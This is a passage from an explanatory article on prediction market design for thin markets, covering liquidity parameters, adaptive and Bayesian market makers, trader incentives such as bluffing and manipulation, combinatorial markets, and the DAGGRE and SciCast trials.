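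If she believes the true chance is 50%, she can keep selling until the price returns to 50% and expect to make about $92 overall. Raising *b* in small steps reduces this kind of profit but doesn't remove it. An overnight increase from $20 to $25 would still guarantee her about $2. Hanson notes that a market maker can lose an unlimited amount if its liquidity keeps changing in predictable ways.

In a busy market, another trader would probably correct the price during the evening and spoil the plan. On a question that gets one trade a month, she could expect her price to be unchanged in the morning. A sponsor of thin markets should therefore not announce increases in the liquidity parameter in advance or tie them to a published formula that lets a trader trigger them.

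### Liquidity that grows with trading

Another solution is to build the adjustment into the cost function. Li and Vaughan, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, illustrate the need with a market on the 2016 American presidential election. An LMSR charges the same for the next Democratic share whether traders hold 100 Democratic shares and no Republican ones, or 10,100 Democratic shares and 10,000 Republican ones. A purchase of a given size also moves the price by the same amount in both cases, although there has been far more trading in the second.

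Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010) proposed a liquidity-sensitive LMSR. It keeps the usual cost function but replaces the fixed *b* with

*b*(**q**) = *α* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + …)

where *α* is a small positive number that the sponsor chooses. With *α* at 0.05, *b* is $10 when traders hold 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and $1,000 when they hold 10,000 of each. In the first case somebody can raise the YES price from 53.5 to 80 cents by buying about 13 shares for $9. In the second, the same move takes about 1,300 shares and $880.

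The starting price in this example is 53.5 cents because the prices no longer sum to $1. With *n* outcomes, their sum can be as high as 1 + *αn* ln *n*, which is $1.07 here. The market maker sells shares but never buys them, to stop traders from profiting by selling one share of each outcome. People who doubt YES must therefore buy NO.

The extra few cents act as a fee that can earn the sponsor a profit. If such a market opens with almost no shares outstanding and ends with 10,000 YES and 10,000 NO shares, the sponsor has collected about $10,693 and pays out $10,000 whichever outcome occurs. She can also make her possible loss as small as she likes by starting the share count lower. But the extra cents discourage small price corrections. When YES and NO both cost 53.5 cents, an analyst who believes the probability is between 46.5% and 53.5% has no reason to trade.

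Li and Vaughan prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They call a market expressive if a trader with enough money can always make the prices match her beliefs, and they show that no market maker in their class can combine expressiveness with liquidity that grows without limit. Their class uses Abernethy and colleagues' general form of cost function but allows lists of prices from a larger set, *Y*, in which prices may sum to more than 1. As trading grows, the brake *R* matters less and the shape of *Y* determines how prices respond. Prices become steady only if the outer edge of *Y* is curved everywhere. If part of the edge is straight, a modest purchase can still move prices along it, however many shares traders hold. An expressive market must include all probabilities that sum to exactly 1, and these form a straight part of the edge.

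The designer can choose how strongly the edge curves. More curvature makes the sponsor more likely to profit, but it also widens the range of beliefs at which nobody trades. Even then, the sponsor profits only if traders trade a lot and disagree. Li and Vaughan's markets also behave like an ordinary LMSR-style market at the start, when *R* still matters, so early traders have more reason to take part than in Othman's design.

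Early traders matter most in thin markets. When a question has only one informed analyst, a liquidity-sensitive LMSR that opens with a tiny *b* lets her set the price for a few cents, but she earns only a few cents for doing so. The design suits a sponsor who can't tell which questions will become popular and is willing to pay very little for the ones that don't.

The liquidity-sensitive LMSR's liquidity can also make it slow to respond to changes after heavy trading. In simulations by Brahma and colleagues, the true value jumped after many people had traded, and this market maker took much longer to catch up than an LMSR with a fixed *b*.

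### A market maker that learns from trades

The Bayesian market maker that Brahma and colleagues built is designed to avoid this delay. Instead of a cost function, it uses a bell curve to represent its estimate of the share's value and its uncertainty. When a trader asks to buy, it quotes a price equal to what the share would be worth on average if she accepted that price, so it breaks even if its assumptions hold. If she accepts, it raises its estimate. If she refuses, it updates as though her valuation lies between the current price and the quote.

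As trades accumulate, the bell curve narrows and the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks. In an earlier version, the curve became so narrow that the price hardly moved in response to later news. The newer version checks whether its last five or ten quotes and traders' responses fit better with its current uncertainty or with twice that amount. A long run of buyers fits the larger uncertainty better, so the program doubles its uncertainty and begins to move its price faster.

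Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, tested this program against an LMSR with human traders. Two groups of people could differ too much for a fair comparison, so the same students traded in both markets at once. They watched a ball move at random inside a square. One market paid according to how often the ball reached the right edge before the left, and the other according to how often it reached the bottom before the top. The LMSR ran one market and the Bayesian program ran the other. Prices ran from 0 to 100, and *b* was 125, which limited the LMSR's loss to 8,664 units of play money. Each of the six rounds lasted about ten minutes:

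| Round | Traders | LMSR profit | Bayesian profit | LMSR price error | Bayesian price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value of 73 | 11 | −1,350 | 47,232 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Value jumps, everyone sees the same ball | 9 | −1,511 | 8,973 | 20.7 | 16.0 |
| Traders see the ball for two minutes only | 17 | −1,602 | 4,084 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Stable value of 19 | 17 | −2,619 | −10,589 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
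| Stable value of 85 | 17 | −3,169 | 9,135 | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| Value jumps, each trader sees a separate ball | 17 | −92 | 20,226 | 8.9 | 6.5 |

The price error is the root mean square distance from the true value, in points. The Bayesian program made more money in five rounds and had the smaller error in four. Some of this was luck. About 30,000 of its profit in the first round came from one student who was willing to buy at 100. In the last round, many students misunderstood how the market would pay, and prices in both markets ended near 60 when the true value was 30. In the round with a true value of 19, traders had to sell shares to correct the price. They sold slowly, which misled the Bayesian program and made it lose more than the LMSR ever could.

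The Bayesian program can lose much more than the LMSR, even when it does better on average. In 1,000 simulated markets where the value occasionally jumped to a random new level, it made an average profit of 603, while the LMSR made an average loss of 1,898. But the Bayesian program's worst loss was 50,184, compared with 8,384 for the LMSR. Later simulations with more sophisticated trading programs produced one loss of 689,536. Losses this large might be tolerable for a sponsor using play money but not for a charity with a fixed budget.

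The student markets were also much busier than the ones that need a subsidy. Each had 63 to 213 trades in about ten minutes, which gave the Bayesian program plenty of data. The program is designed to break even, so informed traders can expect to profit only from other traders' mistakes or the program's wrong assumptions. An analyst trading alone on the bridge question would earn nothing on average unless the program's assumptions were wrong.

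## When traders have reason to reveal what they know

A trader does best by moving an LMSR price to her own probability if she cares only about her average winnings, trades once, has enough money, and has no stake in the price or the outcome beyond her shares. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) proves this for any trader's last trade, when she has no later trade to plan for and so faces an ordinary logarithmic scoring rule. Few real traders meet all these conditions, and the error in the price depends on which one fails.

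### Bluffing and waiting

A trader who can trade again later may gain by first misleading her colleagues. Suppose the harbour bridge will open on time only if the steel arrives by April and the safety inspector approves the foundations. These events are independent, each with a 50% chance, so the market opens at 25%, with *b* set to $100. One analyst has learned from the supplier that the steel will be late, and a colleague has called the inspector. The analyst trades first, then her colleague trades, and then she can trade again.

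If she is honest, she takes the price almost to zero and earns $28.77. If she bluffs, she raises it to 50%, as though the steel were coming, by buying shares that will lose her $40.55. Half the time the inspector has refused, and the colleague takes the price to zero before she can recover anything. Otherwise his news is good, and if he trusts her he might raise the price to 99%. She then takes it to zero and earns $460.52 on that trade. On average, the bluff brings her $190 after the initial loss.

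A sensible colleague would allow for this. Chen and colleagues solve the same game with two coins in place of the steel and the inspector. The first trader can either be honest or feign good news. In equilibrium, where neither trader can gain by changing strategy alone, she bluffs one time in three when her news is bad, and he moves the price only to 75% when his news is good. A bluff then earns her $28.77 on average, the same as honesty. The price can be badly wrong until she trades again. Even when both pieces of news are good and the bridge is certain to open, it stays at 75% because he suspects a bluff. The charity may have to decide about its ferry before she corrects the price.

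She may also prefer to wait. If both analysts are honest, the first to trade on this question expects to make $21.58 and the second $34.66, because each piece of news is worth more to someone who knows the other. Trading first is better when analysts have separate evidence about a single fact that is already settled, such as whether the steel on site is sound. If each has run a test that is right 70% of the time, and the price starts at 50%, the first to trade expects to make $8.23 and the second $6.94.

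Chen and colleagues prove that both examples generalize. When traders' evidence is independent given the true answer, as with the steel tests, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. Honest trading is not an equilibrium if the evidence is independent without conditioning on the answer, as with the supplier and the inspector, and anyone can trade twice. Many real questions fit neither description. Lian Jian and Rahul Sami tested the predictions in laboratory markets in 2012. When traders took turns in a fixed order, those with complementary information delayed more but did not bluff more.

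An analyst can bluff only if there is an informed colleague to mislead, so bluffing is no threat on the charity's sixty-six questions with only one informed analyst. For questions with more than one, the University of Michigan's announcement of Dimitrov and Sami's research, *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* (2008), suggests penalizing later trades. In the formal version, gains and losses shrink with each round. If the analyst's second trade counted for half, she would bluff one time in fifteen instead of one in three, and her colleague would move the forecast to 94%. But on a question that stays open for months, this would also halve the reward for trading on news that arrived after the first round.

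### When the price still gets there

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows that prices can reach the right value without such a penalty. In its model, a few strategic traders each have part of the information and can trade repeatedly as the close approaches. If the security is "separable", its price converges in every equilibrium to the value the traders would give it if they pooled their information. Roughly, a security is separable if, for any shared belief that leaves its value uncertain, at least one trader might have information that changes its expected value. Somebody can then expect to profit by moving the price as long as it is wrong.

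The bridge question is separable because it pays out for exactly one combination of the two pieces of news. A question on whether the supplier and the inspector will give the same answer is not separable. The analyst who knows about the steel and the colleague who knows about the inspector both still put the chance of a match at 50%, so neither has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer. The charity can avoid this by running separate markets on the steel and the inspector.

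Convergence also requires many chances to trade. When several strategic traders trade over a fixed number of periods, Ostrovsky needs an additional condition to show that the final price comes close to the right value. A question that gets one trade a month gives the price few chances to converge.

### Traders with little money

On a yes-or-no question, a trader who runs out of money leaves the price part of the way to her belief. With three or more outcomes, she may not even move it in a straight line towards her belief. Suppose the bridge question has three answers, each priced at one third, with *b* at $100. An analyst would have to risk $120.40 to move all the prices to her beliefs, but she has only $28.77:

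| | By 30 June | Later this year | Next year or never | Her expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 70% | 20% | 10% | $29.68 if she could afford it |
| Straight towards her belief, as far as she can afford | 46.4% | 28.6% | 25.0% | $17.24 |
| Her best trade | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | $19.75 |

Moving the prices straight towards her belief would lose her all her money if the answer was "next year or never", but only $15.42 if it was "later this year". Since she can afford to lose more in the second case, she can bet more heavily on June. With this budget, she would make the same trade whenever she thought June at least twice as likely as each of the other answers, so her colleagues can't tell from the prices whether she considers "later this year" more likely than "next year or never", even if they know how much money she has.

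Fortnow and Sami prove that no smooth scoring rule for three or more outcomes avoids this problem. The problem can also arise when a trader splits one budget between two yes-or-no markets, so it matters to a sponsor with hundreds of such markets.

Under the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, each trader deposits money from her budget and states her belief. If the deposit is a tenth of the most that any permitted trade could lose, the forecast moves a tenth of the way to her belief, and she receives a tenth of the usual gain or loss. She therefore does best by depositing her whole budget and stating her true belief, and the sponsor's maximum loss does not rise.

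But the price moves much less under this scheme. The logarithmic rule needs a minimum probability here, because the possible loss would otherwise be unlimited. With a minimum of 1%, the largest possible loss is $458.50. The analyst's $28.77 would raise the June price only from 33.3% to 35.6%, and she would expect to earn $1.86. Fortnow and Sami accept that each forecast becomes less informative, but argue that later traders' ability to work out the analyst's belief may compensate. In a market with one informed analyst, no later trader will work it out. A charity that uses points would do better to give the analyst more points.

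### Traders who dislike risk

A cautious trader's wealth can also affect how far the price is from her belief when she stops trading. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, model traders who become less cautious as they grow richer. They prove that such a trader always makes at least a small bet in the direction of her belief, because the risk on a very small bet is negligible. But each further share she buys widens the gap between her wealth if she is right and if she is wrong, while the rising price reduces her expected gain.

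Suppose an analyst believes an event has an 80% chance, the price is 50%, and the market maker's liquidity parameter *b* is $100. Suppose also that she is risk-averse, so that a given percentage change in her wealth matters equally to her however much she has. If she has $50, she stops buying when the price reaches 60.5%. With $200 she stops at 71%, and with $1,000 at 78%. Another trader who agreed with her could move the price further, but in a market with few traders it may stay where she left it.

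### Questions that take years to settle

Money in a bet can't earn anything elsewhere until the question resolves. Suppose an analyst believes the bridge has a 60% chance and the price is 50%. With *b* at $100, it costs her $22.31 to raise the price to 60%, and she expects a profit of $2.01, or 9% of her stake. That is a good return over a few months but a poor one over five years:

| Time until resolution | Yearly return from moving the price to 60% | Where she stops if savings pay 4% |
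|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18.9% | 58.8% |
| 1 year | 9.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 years | 4.4% | 55.5% |
| 5 years | 1.7% | She does not trade |

On the five-year question, even the first share is a bad investment. Fifty cents in savings would grow to 60.8 cents, but she expects the share to pay only 60. Nobody whose belief lies between 39.2% and 60.8% would trade, so a price of 50% could reflect an even chance or an error that nobody finds worth correcting. Raising *b* doesn't help, because it multiplies the stake and the profit by the same factor.

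Paying interest on the stake solves the problem if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. If the exchange paid Polymarket's rate of 3.25% a year, the analyst would raise the five-year price to about 57.5%. An interest-free loan for 80% of her stake would have the same effect, but the lender would then have to collect from traders whose bets fail, which is a serious problem when they are betting real money.

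Traders can't earn interest on play money elsewhere, but they still compare returns across questions. Bayesian Investor's *Manifold Markets* (2024) gives the example of a ten-year question on head transplants, where an almost certain bet on NO returned less than 1% a year. Bayesian Investor expected to do better on questions that resolved sooner. He also describes two features that keep traders from running out of play money while they wait. Manifold in effect lets them buy on credit, and it gives new units to people who trade every day. A charity that issues its own points could copy both features at no cost.

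### Traders who want a particular price

Some people care what price the market shows, including employees whose own project is being forecast. Suppose the contractor's manager wants the bridge to look on schedule and spends $91.63 to raise the price from 50% to 80%. If the true chance is 50%, he loses $22.31 on average, and anyone who knows this can gain the same amount on average by moving the price back to 50%.

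Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that such losses can improve forecasts by attracting informed traders. Suppose an analyst's research will show that the bridge's chance is either 80% or 20%, each equally likely. At a price of 50%, the research earns her $19.27 on average, less than the $30 her time is worth. If the manager has pushed the price to 80%, it earns her $41.59 on average. Without the research, she couldn't safely bet against the higher price, because the buyer might have been a colleague with good news.

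In Hanson and Oprea's model, the other traders don't know exactly which price the manipulator wants. They allow for his average target, so it has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about his target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profit from becoming informed.

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter studied manipulation in a laboratory order book by paying some traders extra if prices were high. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they accepted offers, and the market was no less accurate.

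The largest field experiment found less resistance. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They traded to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on another site. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed large temporary bets on racehorses in the 1990s, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

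Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their price changes lasted because a price moved by 5 points is still believable. In their model, traders who learn from the price treat part of a manipulation as information. Traders also earn little by correcting it, about 10 cents on average for moving a price from 55% back to a true 50% with *b* at $20.

These results explain why thin markets are easier to manipulate. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on a trader who can investigate, has money left to bet and returns before the sponsor uses the forecast. On the charity's question, the only such trader may be an analyst who checks the market once a month. A larger *b* makes manipulation more expensive and raises the reward for correcting it, but the analyst also needs more money to restore the price. The charity could instead require staff to trade under their own names, and could check any large move before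 acting on it. Trading under their own names would make staff somewhat less candid, since anonymity lets junior staff contradict their managers.

A trader may also be able to change the outcome. Koleman Strumpf, introducing the special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets on corporate markets, warns that employees could sabotage a project to win a bet against it, and that causing a failure is far easier than causing a success. With *b* at $20, traders can win at most $13.86 from the market maker on a question that opened at 50%, which gives them little reason to sabotage a project.

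### Prizes for the best trader

A prize for the top trader can make a losing bet attractive. Suppose the charity gives each of its five analysts 1,000 points and promises $1,000 to whoever finishes with the most. Shortly before the end, one analyst still has 1,000 points and the leader has 1,500. A question is priced at 50%, which she thinks is right, and *b* is 2,000 points. If she doesn't trade, she can't win. If she spends 668 points on YES and the event happens, she gains 500 and ties the leader, and spending slightly more would put her ahead. The bet loses 84 points on average, but it gives her an even chance at the prize. It also moves the forecast from 50%, which was correct, to 64%.

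The leader, by contrast, may refuse a bet that she expects to win, because losing could drop her out of first place and winning would not increase her prize. She may also copy her closest rival's bets to protect her lead.

If the charity instead awards the $1,000 by lottery, with each point worth a 0.02% chance of winning, the analyst's bet would reduce her chance by 1.7 percentage points on average. That is an expected loss of about $17, so she leaves the price alone. The lottery also keeps risk aversion from making traders cautious, because each trader either wins the prize or doesn't, and one who wants it will maximize her chance of winning.

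This holds exactly only if every point adds the same amount to her chance of winning. If the charity always draws a winner from the tickets outstanding, each extra point adds slightly less to her chance than the one before, which makes her a little too cautious. The charity can avoid this by printing a fixed number of tickets, enough to cover any total the traders might reach, and awarding nothing if it draws a ticket nobody holds.

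Lotteries work less well when the sponsor doesn't know who the traders are. Fortnow and Sami cite a result by Dimitrov, Sami and Marina Epelman on markets that have a limited subsidy and must work for traders with any attitude to risk, without the sponsor knowing which. If such a market must also stop people from profiting by splitting a trade among several accounts, its rewards must shrink exponentially as more traders join. A charity with five known analysts can prevent this splitting by giving each of them one account.

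## Linked questions and combinatorial markets

Many of the charity's questions are linked. The harbour bridge is more likely to open on time if the city lets the contractor work at night, so the charity might also ask whether the city will grant a night-work permit. If the two questions have separate markets, an analyst who knows how much night work would help cannot bet on that knowledge, and news about the permit doesn't change the bridge forecast until somebody trades in the bridge market. A combinatorial market accepts bets on combinations of events, including bets on one event given another. Its program works out how each trade should change the forecasts on linked questions, so the charity's few analysts don't have to make the same correction in several places.

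### A bet on one event given another

Let A be the event that the city grants the permit, and B the event that the bridge opens on time. One LMSR covers the four joint outcomes, each of which opens at 25%, with *b* at $100. An analyst believes that B has an 80% chance if A happens, while the opening prices imply 50%. She has no opinion about the permit itself. When she raises the chance of B given A to 80%, the prices change like this:

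| Joint outcome | Old price | New price | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, bridge on time | 25% | 40% | $47.00 |
| Permit, bridge late | 25% | 10% | −$91.63 |
| No permit, bridge on time | 25% | 25% | $0 |
| No permit, bridge late | 25% | 25% | $0 |

The chance of a permit stays at 50%, and the chance that the bridge opens on time rises from 50% to 65%. The trader's possible gain and loss are the same as if she had raised an ordinary bridge market from 50% to 80%, except that the market maker cancels her bet if the city refuses the permit.

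Suppose a colleague who knows nothing about construction then hears from the city that a permit is likely, and raises A to 90%. The program scales up the two outcomes that include a permit in proportion, to 72% and 18%, and scales the other two down to 5% each. The bridge forecast rises to 77%, which neither analyst could have worked out alone.

The two no-permit prices, and therefore the permit forecast, do not change because the LMSR never moves the price of an outcome on which the trader neither gains nor loses. It is the only market scoring rule with this property. Hanson proves that the LMSR also preserves conditional independence involving questions outside the bet. For example, if the forecasts treat Wednesday's rain as independent of Monday's once Tuesday's weather is known, a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday leaves that independence intact.

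The reward for a conditional correction depends on how likely the condition is. The analyst would expect to earn $19.27 on the ordinary bridge market but only $9.64 here, because there is an even chance that the market maker cancels her bet. If the permit had a 5% chance, she would expect 96 cents. A sponsor who wants accurate forecasts conditional on unlikely events therefore needs a much larger *b* than one who wants the same accuracy for likely events.

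### The cost of every combination

A market on *k* yes-or-no questions has 2ᵏ joint outcomes. If all the outcomes open at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln(2ᵏ), or *k* × *b* ln 2, which is also the maximum total loss on *k* separate markets. For the permit and the bridge, that maximum is $138.63. With 200 questions and *b* at $10, it is $1,386, even though the joint market has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ outcomes.

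A joint market can cost the sponsor less than separate markets if the sponsor already knows something about how the questions are linked. When traders eventually learn every answer, the sponsor expects to pay *b* times the entropy of the opening prices, and Hanson points out that the entropy of a joint forecast never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts. If the charity had opened the joint market at the prices the analyst left, and those prices were right, it would expect to pay $128.99, compared with $134.06 in two separate markets opened at 50% and 65%.

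When the charity links the questions, a colleague who cares only about the bridge pays the same as she would in a separate market, because the cost of betting on an event in a joint LMSR depends only on that event's current price and *b*.

### Why the prices are hard to compute

The LMSR's price formula adds up one exponential term for every joint outcome. Twenty yes-or-no questions need 1,048,576 terms, and each further question doubles the number. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) puts the limit of direct calculation at about 20 related questions. A charity whose 200 questions fall into unrelated groups of ten can run twenty joint markets with 1,024 outcomes each, but it can't divide the questions this way if links connect the whole collection.

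LMSR prices can stay hard to compute even when the market restricts what people may bet on. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) prove in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that LMSR pricing is #P-hard when every bet joins just two events, as in "the city grants a permit or the bridge opens on time". A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly.

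The proof uses a market to count the solutions to a logic puzzle. The puzzle has *N* events and *k* statements, each of the form "this event or that one", and a solution is a joint outcome that makes all the statements true. Suppose traders buy *b* × *N* ln 2 shares in each statement. Each purchase multiplies the exponential term of every outcome that fits the statement by 2ᴺ. An outcome that fits all *k* statements then has a term of 2ᵏᴺ, and if the puzzle has a solution, the terms of all the other outcomes add up to less than 2ᵏᴺ. Dividing the sum of all the terms by 2ᵏᴺ and rounding down therefore gives the number of solutions. This sum can be calculated from the cost function, so a program that could always price these bets quickly could also count the solutions quickly.

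Chen and colleagues find the same hardness in races, where the outcome is a complete finishing order, when traders can bet only on a given horse finishing in a given position or only on one horse beating another. With bets on positions, a computer can quickly match willing traders with each other, so the hard part is quoting an LMSR price to a trader who has no counterparty. For these bets, they propose an approximation that keeps a table with one price for each horse in each position. After a trade, the program raises the relevant prices, then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. With twenty horses, it stores 400 prices instead of one for each of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ finishing orders, and the market maker's loss still has a limit.

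These results apply to the worst case. Designers can price many questions quickly if they limit which questions are directly linked, tolerate some inconsistent prices, or use a special structure such as the order of dates.

### Networks of questions

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect questions that depend directly on one another. It stores each question's probability given only the questions that point to it. For a chain of 200 yes-or-no questions, each depending directly only on the one before, the network would need 399 numbers.

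Suppose the charity adds a third question, on whether the ferry company will cut its harbour route this year. The chance of a cut is 90% if the bridge opens on time and 30% if it doesn't, and the permit affects the ferry only through the bridge. Sun and colleagues' method would keep one small table for the permit and the bridge, and another for the bridge and the ferry. To get the probability of a joint outcome, it multiplies the matching entries in the two tables and divides by the probability of the bridge outcome they share. When the analyst raises the chance of an on-time opening given a permit to 80%, the program updates the permit table, calculates the new bridge forecast of 65%, and uses it to update the ferry table. The chance of a route cut rises from 60% to 69% without any trade on the ferry question.

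The LMSR suits this method because its profits are logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A trader's possible gains and losses therefore split into the same small tables as the probabilities, and the program can find her largest possible loss without listing every outcome. This lets her back several bets with the same money. Suppose she raises the bridge forecast to 80% on the condition that the city grants a permit, and lowers it to 20% on the condition that the city refuses. Each bet can lose $91.63, but the market maker will cancel the one whose condition isn't met. A program that treated the bets separately would reserve $183.26, while Sun and colleagues' program would reserve $91.63. In a market with few traders, the smaller reserve could determine whether anyone corrects a forecast.

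Calculation slows when many questions are directly linked, because each yes-or-no question added to a probability table doubles the table's size. Sun and colleagues tested random networks of 30 to 960 yes-or-no questions and found that speed depended little on the number of questions. Their program easily handled networks whose largest tables covered about 11 questions, but slowed noticeably when they covered about 21. In a simulated market with 37 questions and eight trades a minute, the program rejected 4% of trades because it was still processing an earlier one. This would not be a problem in a market that gets one trade a month per question.

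The network also limits what traders can express. If night work would make the ferry company cut its route even without a bridge, an analyst who knows this cannot express it in a bet, because the permit and the ferry share no table. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) identifies exactly which bets leave the structure of a suitable network intact. For other bets, the program has to add a link or use an approximation. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a compromise used in SciCast, a science and technology market. Users could add links if they staked a minimum amount, which made them pay for the extra computation. The methods supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000.

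### Separate markets with consistent prices

Another approach lets people bet on any combination but gives up perfect consistency between prices. On the exchange Intrade, the price of Mitt Romney winning the first five Republican primaries of 2012 could rise above the price of his winning Iowa, which was one of the five. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, by Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, describes a market maker that keeps a separate LMSR for each question or small group, so it can quote prices quickly. After a trade, it searches for contradictions and makes the trades that remove them.

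Suppose the charity runs one market on the permit and another on "permit and bridge on time", each with *b* at $100. The permit stands at 40% and the combination at 45%, but the combination can't be more likely than the permit alone. The program buys 10.2 permit shares and sells 10.2 combination shares, which brings both prices to 42.5%. These trades bring in 26 cents and can never cost anything later, because whenever the combination pays, so does the permit. If the program didn't make them, a trader could collect the 26 cents just by noticing the inconsistency.

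The program applies subtler rules to longer combinations. For instance, the chance that at least one of several events happens must be at least the sum of their individual chances minus the sum of the chances of each pair happening together. The program doesn't find every contradiction. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) describes a more thorough method, which periodically runs general optimization software to make prices consistent, and tests it on bets about the 2010 American college basketball tournament.

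The separate markets expose the sponsor to a larger loss. With *b* at $100, a joint LMSR on three questions can lose at most $207.94. Separate markets on the three questions and on each of the three pairs could lose up to $623.83 in total, before counting what the program earns by removing contradictions. A sponsor can limit this loss by setting a lower *b* on complicated combinations, and markets that nobody uses cost nothing.

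Dudík and colleagues tested the design on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people gave before the 2008 American presidential election. They treated each estimate as a trader who arrives once with a fixed budget. On the ten states where they could also run an exact LMSR, their market maker forecast better than unconnected markets at every budget except those close to $1. It beat the exact LMSR on squared error and came close to it on the logarithmic score. The simulated traders did not react to each other's trades, as real traders would have.

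### An election market with millions of possible bets

A real market, WiseQ, then used the design from 16 September 2012 until election day on 6 November. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues report that 437 people made 3,137 trades with play money. They could bet on combinations such as one party winning both Ohio and Pennsylvania, or an unbroken path of Republican states from Mexico to Canada. About one purchase in six was a combination of races. Of the 514 different bets bought, 261 attracted only one trader, so an order book would probably have left most of those without a counterparty.

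For most of the period, WiseQ forecast the presidential race in each state better than PredictWise, a website that combined polls, other prediction markets and a statistical model. It did slightly worse on Senate races. For pairs of states, it did better than two simple ways of combining PredictWise's forecasts, one of which treated states as independent. The traders deserve only part of the credit for the presidential forecasts, because the organisers' opening prices were already very accurate. They improved much more on the opening prices for the Senate, House and governors' races.

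To see whether the links helped, the researchers replayed the trades under different settings. With the best *b* for each design, linked markets had a better logarithmic score than unlinked ones in all three groups of bets examined. On squared error, the links clearly helped only in the Senate, House and governors' group, and unlinked markets did slightly better on presidential bets. The researchers had to assume that people would have placed the same orders at different prices, and guess the highest price each buyer would have paid.

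The best *b* was about 3,000 points for presidential questions and about 20 for the less popular Senate, House and governors' questions. WiseQ used between 350 and 1,000 for all of them. Dudík and colleagues conclude that different kinds of bets need different liquidity. A sponsor with hundreds of linked questions faces the same problem, since a single joint LMSR has only one *b*.

### Bets on dates and numbers

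A yes-or-no question about 30 June gives the charity little information about how many weeks of ferry service it will need. The charity could instead let people bet that the bridge will open between any two dates. Carnegie Mellon University ran such a market on when its new computer science building would open, using an LMSR with 365 outcomes, one for each day of the year.

An ordinary LMSR slows as the number of possible answers grows, because it adds up a term for each one. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, arrange the possible answers in a tree. The top covers the whole range, each branch splits its range in two, and every branch stores a subtotal of the terms below it. Pricing a range requires only the subtotals along one or two paths through the tree. For the S&P 500 index measured to the cent, with 524,288 possible values, this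 takes a few dozen steps instead of half a million. The prices are exactly those of the LMSR. The tree splits only where a trader has put the end of a range, so it stays small in a market with few traders.

Finer answers still raise the maximum loss. With *b* at $100, a question with 365 possible dates can cost the sponsor up to $590, and one with 524,288 possible values up to $1,317. A second design runs several LMSRs side by side on the same question, from coarse ranges to fine ones, and removes contradictions between them. Because each has its own *b*, the sponsor can offer less money for precision. If the first market had two ranges and a *b* of $50, and each further market doubled the number of ranges and halved *b*, the total loss could never exceed $138.63, however many markets the sponsor added. The charity could pay well for information on whether the bridge will open before or after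 the summer and very little for the exact day.

### DAGGRE and SciCast

George Mason University ran the longest trials of linked questions, with money from IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services. Researchers had previously tested such markets mainly in laboratories, as in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009). One of the George Mason trials, DAGGRE, covered foreign affairs and ran from September 2011 to May 2013. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) reports that it had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. DAGGRE paid users a total of $3,000 a month, about $10 each, regardless of how well they forecast.

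DAGGRE ran for much of that time without combination bets. It added them about a year before *Announcing*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, introduced SciCast as its successor. The team rewrote the software from scratch to handle ten times as many users and questions. George Mason University opened SciCast to the public in January 2014. Its launch announcement, *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014), gives the example of a forecast that put the chance of Amazon delivering packages commercially by drone before the end of 2017 at slightly over 50%.

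SciCast had many users but was still a thin market. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues report in *SciCast* (2015) that it had more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, or about one per question every four days. Twardy reports in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (2018) that it collected 130,000 probabilities in 540 days, an average of 13 per participant. Most users played for points. Small payments for activity produced large bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

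From November 2014 to March 2015, the team offered Amazon credit for accuracy, with $2,250 for each of the top 15 participants and $225 for each of the next 135. The prizes came to $64,125 for four months, which must have been much less than the cost of writing the software twice. Because the prizes depended on rank, someone just outside the top 15 had a reason to gamble.

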